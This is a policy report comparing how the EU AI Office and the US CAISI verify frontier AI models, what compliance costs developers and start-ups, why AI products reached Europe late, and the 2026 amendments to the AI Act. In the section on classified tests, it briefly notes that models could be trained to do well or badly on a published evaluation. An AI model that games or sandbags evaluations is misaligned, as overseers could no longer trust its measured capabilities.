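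Fines deter more when the regulator has enough skilled staff to catch violations. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can gain €50 million by skipping six weeks of tests, and the maximum fine is €600 million. If it expects a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million, so skipping the tests pays. At 20%, the expected fine could reach €120 million. The Commission could make the same law a much stronger deterrent by hiring more people who can recognise a bad risk assessment.

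### Checking a compute figure

The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, while CAISI has to rely on agreements with developers unless the model is open-weight. Even with the EU's powers, some facts are much easier to check than others.

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

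This amount of compute is below the EU's threshold. But if the developer actually used 18 trillion tokens, training would have taken 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. An official who can inspect the model's parameters can count them and confirm the reported parameter count. The official can't determine the number of tokens from the parameters, and would need the training logs, which the developer keeps.

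Records from a cloud company would be a more independent source. If 10,000 chips each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the smaller training run would take 26 days and the larger one 31. The bill would show the extra five days but not how efficiently the chips worked, so the developer could say that they had been slow. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and the gap here is only 20%. Hardware records would more easily expose a developer that had reported a third of its true compute.

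The November open letter that Uuk summarises asked for the capacity to make this kind of check. But a developer that reports a figure below the threshold may never be inspected. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool. An employee who knows the real token count could use it to tell the Office whether the reported figure is right.

CAISI has less to check, because no federal rule now requires developers to report their compute. CAISI can count the parameters of an open-weight model after downloading it, but it would have to rely on the developer's figure for the amount of training data.

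### Checking a test result

Authorities can verify test results more easily than compute because they can repeat the tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 3 of 50 hacking tasks (6%). The AI Office runs the same tasks with better tools and more attempts, and the model solves 15 (30%). The developer may have reported its result honestly but badly underestimated what the model can do. To find this out, the Office needs enough computing power, the right version of the model, and staff who know how to get the best performance from it.

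If the Office can't repeat a test, it has to rely on the Model Report, which may contain only five random examples from each evaluation. If the developer marks 20% of the answers wrongly, the five examples have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of including at least one of those answers. If it marks 2% wrongly, the chance is only about 10%. Five examples are therefore likely to reveal frequent marking errors but will usually miss rare ones, and the Office also has to trust that the developer chose them at random.

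CAISI can also repeat tests on any model it has access to. American testers may be better at judging whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, since they can compare its answers with classified knowledge. But if a developer withdraws from its agreement, CAISI has no power of its own to demand renewed access to the model.

Both authorities depend heavily on developers for information about what happens inside the company. Officials can't rerun a past incident or tell from a finished model who had access to it during training, though the AI Office can at least demand the records. Outside auditors with regular access could check more of this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies.

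### Public rules and classified tests

The EU's compute threshold, the Commission's guidelines and the Code are public, so outsiders can debate whether the rules make sense. They usually can't tell whether a particular model meets the rules, because the full Model Reports are confidential. They have to trust the AI Office to read the reports properly, and some politicians don't trust it to do so. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the enforcement of the Act "not on the level" he would like.

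In the United States, outsiders can't examine the classified test. They also can't examine most of the rules for using it, because the administration hasn't published its framework. The public may be losing access to CAISI's own results as well. In June 2026, the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd wanted publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

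Some secrecy is justified. A published set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least 60 of the 100 tasks in a classified test, but a programming error makes ten of the tasks impossible. A model that solves 58 would not be covered, although it solved 64% of the tasks that worked. If the test were public, a developer or an academic would probably have spotted the error. The outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposes might catch it in a classified test.

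The US government could keep the tasks in its classified test secret and still publish the criteria, error rates and a summary of each result. CAISI published enough about its DeepSeek evaluation for readers to question the choice of models and topics. Until the government publishes similar detail about the classified test, the public cannot know whether that test is better than any the AI Office could run.

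The EU's arrangement seems the better one to build on, because its main weakness is a shortage of qualified staff, which money can partly fix. For now, American officials may well know more about what the strongest models can do, because developers give them early access to nearly finished ones. The AI Office has a clearer right to demand the same information, but too few staff to use that right fully.

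## What each approach costs and how quickly it can change

More staff for the AI Office would cost taxpayers money, but opponents of binding duties worry more about what companies pay. The direct cost seems small for developers of the largest models and much heavier for a small company with a high-risk product.

### What a model developer pays

One detailed estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, combined public data with interviews at AI companies and evaluation organisations. Its figures imply these extra costs for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP:

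- About €483,000 for internal evaluation, with five extra people working for four months at San Francisco salaries.
- About €138,000 for outside evaluators, including a second round because the model failed the first.
- About €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing, testing and correcting a product.

The total cost of about €980,000 is 0.42% of the €234 million that The Future Society expected a developer to invest in such a model. For a model trained with ten times the compute, the cost rises only to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of nearly €2 billion. For a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the share is 1.34%. This supports Sacks's point that large developers bear fixed costs most easily, although the EU's heaviest duties mostly don't apply to models as small as the last example.

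The estimate probably understates what developers pay now. The Future Society based it on the Parliament's draft of June 2023, before the Code of Practice existed, and left out the incident reports, six-monthly updates and protection against theft that signatories have since promised. The €234 million also includes chips that the developer can reuse. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training alone, for a model at the threshold, at tens of millions of euros. The estimated €980,000 is about 2% of a €50 million training run. If compliance cost ten times as much, it would be about 4% of the full investment but 20% of the training run.

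Even that would probably not stop a company that can afford such a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that the few companies required to submit a structured case for a model's safety would have the money to prepare one. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even the most intensive requirements of that draft mostly feasible for big companies. Some of the work isn't new either. Daws (2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code.

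Delaying a launch for outside evaluation could cost a developer far more than the paperwork. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn €5 million a day. A four-week delay would lose it €140 million in sales. The developer can avoid most of this loss by having the evaluators work while it prepares the launch, unless they find a serious problem.

### What a small company pays

The travel company with the fine-tuned chatbot, described earlier, has few duties under the AI Act and pays almost nothing to meet them.

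A start-up with a hiring tool faces different costs because its product is high-risk. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as The Future Society cites it, put technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system at about €330,000. If the start-up spends €2 million developing the tool, these two items add about 18%. The share would be lower for its next product, which could use the same management system.

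Other estimates vary widely. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Commission expected the rules to add 6% to 10% to investment in high-risk systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of up to 17% of a system's total cost and another of up to €400,000 for some systems. That paper argues for automating compliance, and high figures help its case. The Commission's estimates are for its original proposal, not the final Act.

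In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The 16-point difference is a better measure of Europe's disadvantage than the 60%. The AI Act's high-risk rules didn't apply yet, so any delays must have come from preparing for them or from other laws.

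### What following the Generative AI Profile costs

NIST's Profile is free and a company chooses how much of it to follow, so the cost is mainly staff time. The imagined bank checks 200 of its chatbot's conversations each week. At three minutes each and $60 an hour, that takes 10 hours a week and costs about $31,000 a year. Writing and marking the 500 test questions, at ten minutes each, adds about $5,000.

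A field test with hundreds of customers would cost much more, and the bank could leave it out. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the start-up with the hiring tool won't be able to skip a required test, even if the test is expensive.

### Products that reached Europe late

Technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late launches, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Those rules can include laws other than the AI Act, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give competitors fair access.

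In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the DMA, a competition law. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give competing assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. The Commission said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the DMA stopped it from launching.

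In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts.

It is less clear why OpenAI left the EU and the United Kingdom out when it launched Sora, its video generator, in late 2024. Fortune (2025) called Sora the latest casualty of European regulation. But the AI Act can't explain Sora's absence from the United Kingdom, where the Act doesn't apply, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models had not yet begun in the EU.

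*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the cases.

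Most delays did not keep Europeans from the best model of the time. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late. European developers could still use it through the API from the same day as Americans.

These findings don't rule out the AI Act delaying a model, because the data cover only ten months of its duties on general-purpose models and end before the Commission could enforce them. StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse arrived in the EU in December 2026, three months after its American launch. That gap falls within the enforcement period, but the timing alone doesn't establish which law, if any, caused it. Companies' own explanations also need some caution because, according to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make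 a political point.

### Do clear rules increase adoption?

Supporters of the EU's approach argue that companies will buy more AI if they can trust it. A hospital, for example, can't inspect the model inside an AI assistant it buys. If the law makes the developer document the model's limitations, the assistant's supplier can spend less time investigating them and answer the hospital's questions sooner.

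If the documents are useful, downstream companies could together save more than the developer spends. If 2,000 companies each saved 20 hours at €50 an hour, they would save €2 million, about twice The Future Society's estimate of the developer's cost.

*How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that EU officials say following the Code may lower companies' administrative costs. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Virkkunen also promised "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", but both statements are promises rather than measured results.

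GovAI's comparison of the EU with the UK is better evidence that clarity matters. Their data protection laws are similar, but the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Delays also became rarer over time, possibly because regulators had clarified more of the rules. But companies were also gaining experience and had more reason to sell everywhere, so clearer rules may explain only part of the decline. The study measures whether companies offered their models, not whether hospitals and banks trusted the models enough to buy them.

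In September 2026, OpenAI changed its position and called for binding national safety rules (Euronews, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). A company might want such rules because it values predictability, or because they would also bind its competitors.

### The price of criteria nobody can read

American developers face little federal paperwork, but they can't predict whether the government will want to review a model. If the developer that expects €5 million a day sees a 25% chance that a review will delay its launch by 30 days, its expected loss is €37.5 million. Even at a 1% chance, the expected loss would be €1.5 million, more than The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules.

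A review need not delay a launch, since a developer can submit the model while still preparing to release it. But developers can't plan for this reliably without knowing which models are covered. EU law also has vague criteria, but they are published.

Customers also bear some of the burden. When the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, users everywhere lost access for more than two weeks. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) treats the episode as a warning about Europe's dependence on models it doesn't build. GovAI found no company that delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Europe in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

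### What the EU postponed in 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the first substantive changes to the AI Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed the duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

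The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay in applying the rules to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess what the standards would require and perhaps redo their compliance work later.

The postponement may last longer for some products. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. This spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and leave flawed designs unchanged.

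The amendments also reduce the cost for smaller companies. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million can use simplified technical documentation. The start-up's 18% should therefore fall, although the old estimates don't show by how much.

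Steptoe notes that the regulation neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule. With some exceptions, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The recitals call for enough permanent technical staff but leave funding to the EU's budget negotiations.

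The EU also tightened some rules. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

### Which approach has changed faster?

Negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026, after six months of work, according to AI Central. Parliament approved them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk deadline. A start-up that had prepared on time for that deadline had therefore already spent much of its compliance budget, 16 months earlier than necessary.

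The documents that matter most for reusable models have changed less:

| Document | Original date | Changes since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Agreed in December 2023, in force since August 2024 | Still 10^25 FLOP |
| Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Simpler approval procedure for codes since July 2026 |
| AI RMF | January 2023 | White House request for edits in July 2025; draft successor in December 2026 |
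| Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | Separate NIST documents on monitoring and incidents in 2026 |

The Code came out about two months late, according to *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). NIST took almost four years to draft a successor to the AI RMF, although it needed no vote in Congress. It added new guidance more quickly, publishing practices for incidents during training and evaluation three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, though it had begun working on incidents before then.

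The Commission could likewise have changed the compute threshold without a new law, so official priorities seem to explain the delay better than the difficulty of legislating.

The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes a study that calls the EU's rules a "rigidity trap", hard to change but not hard to remove, and the recent amendments a "partial retreat". These descriptions fit the high-risk rules, where legislators found it easier to move a deadline than to finish the standards. They fit the rules for general-purpose models less well, because the amendments did not change those duties.

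American policy can change much faster when a president acts directly. Biden's order requiring developers to report on their largest training runs lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it in a day. The White House later set up its review of cyber capabilities within about two months of ordering it. The next president could end that review just as quickly, so developers have less reason to invest in complying with it than with a law they expect to last.
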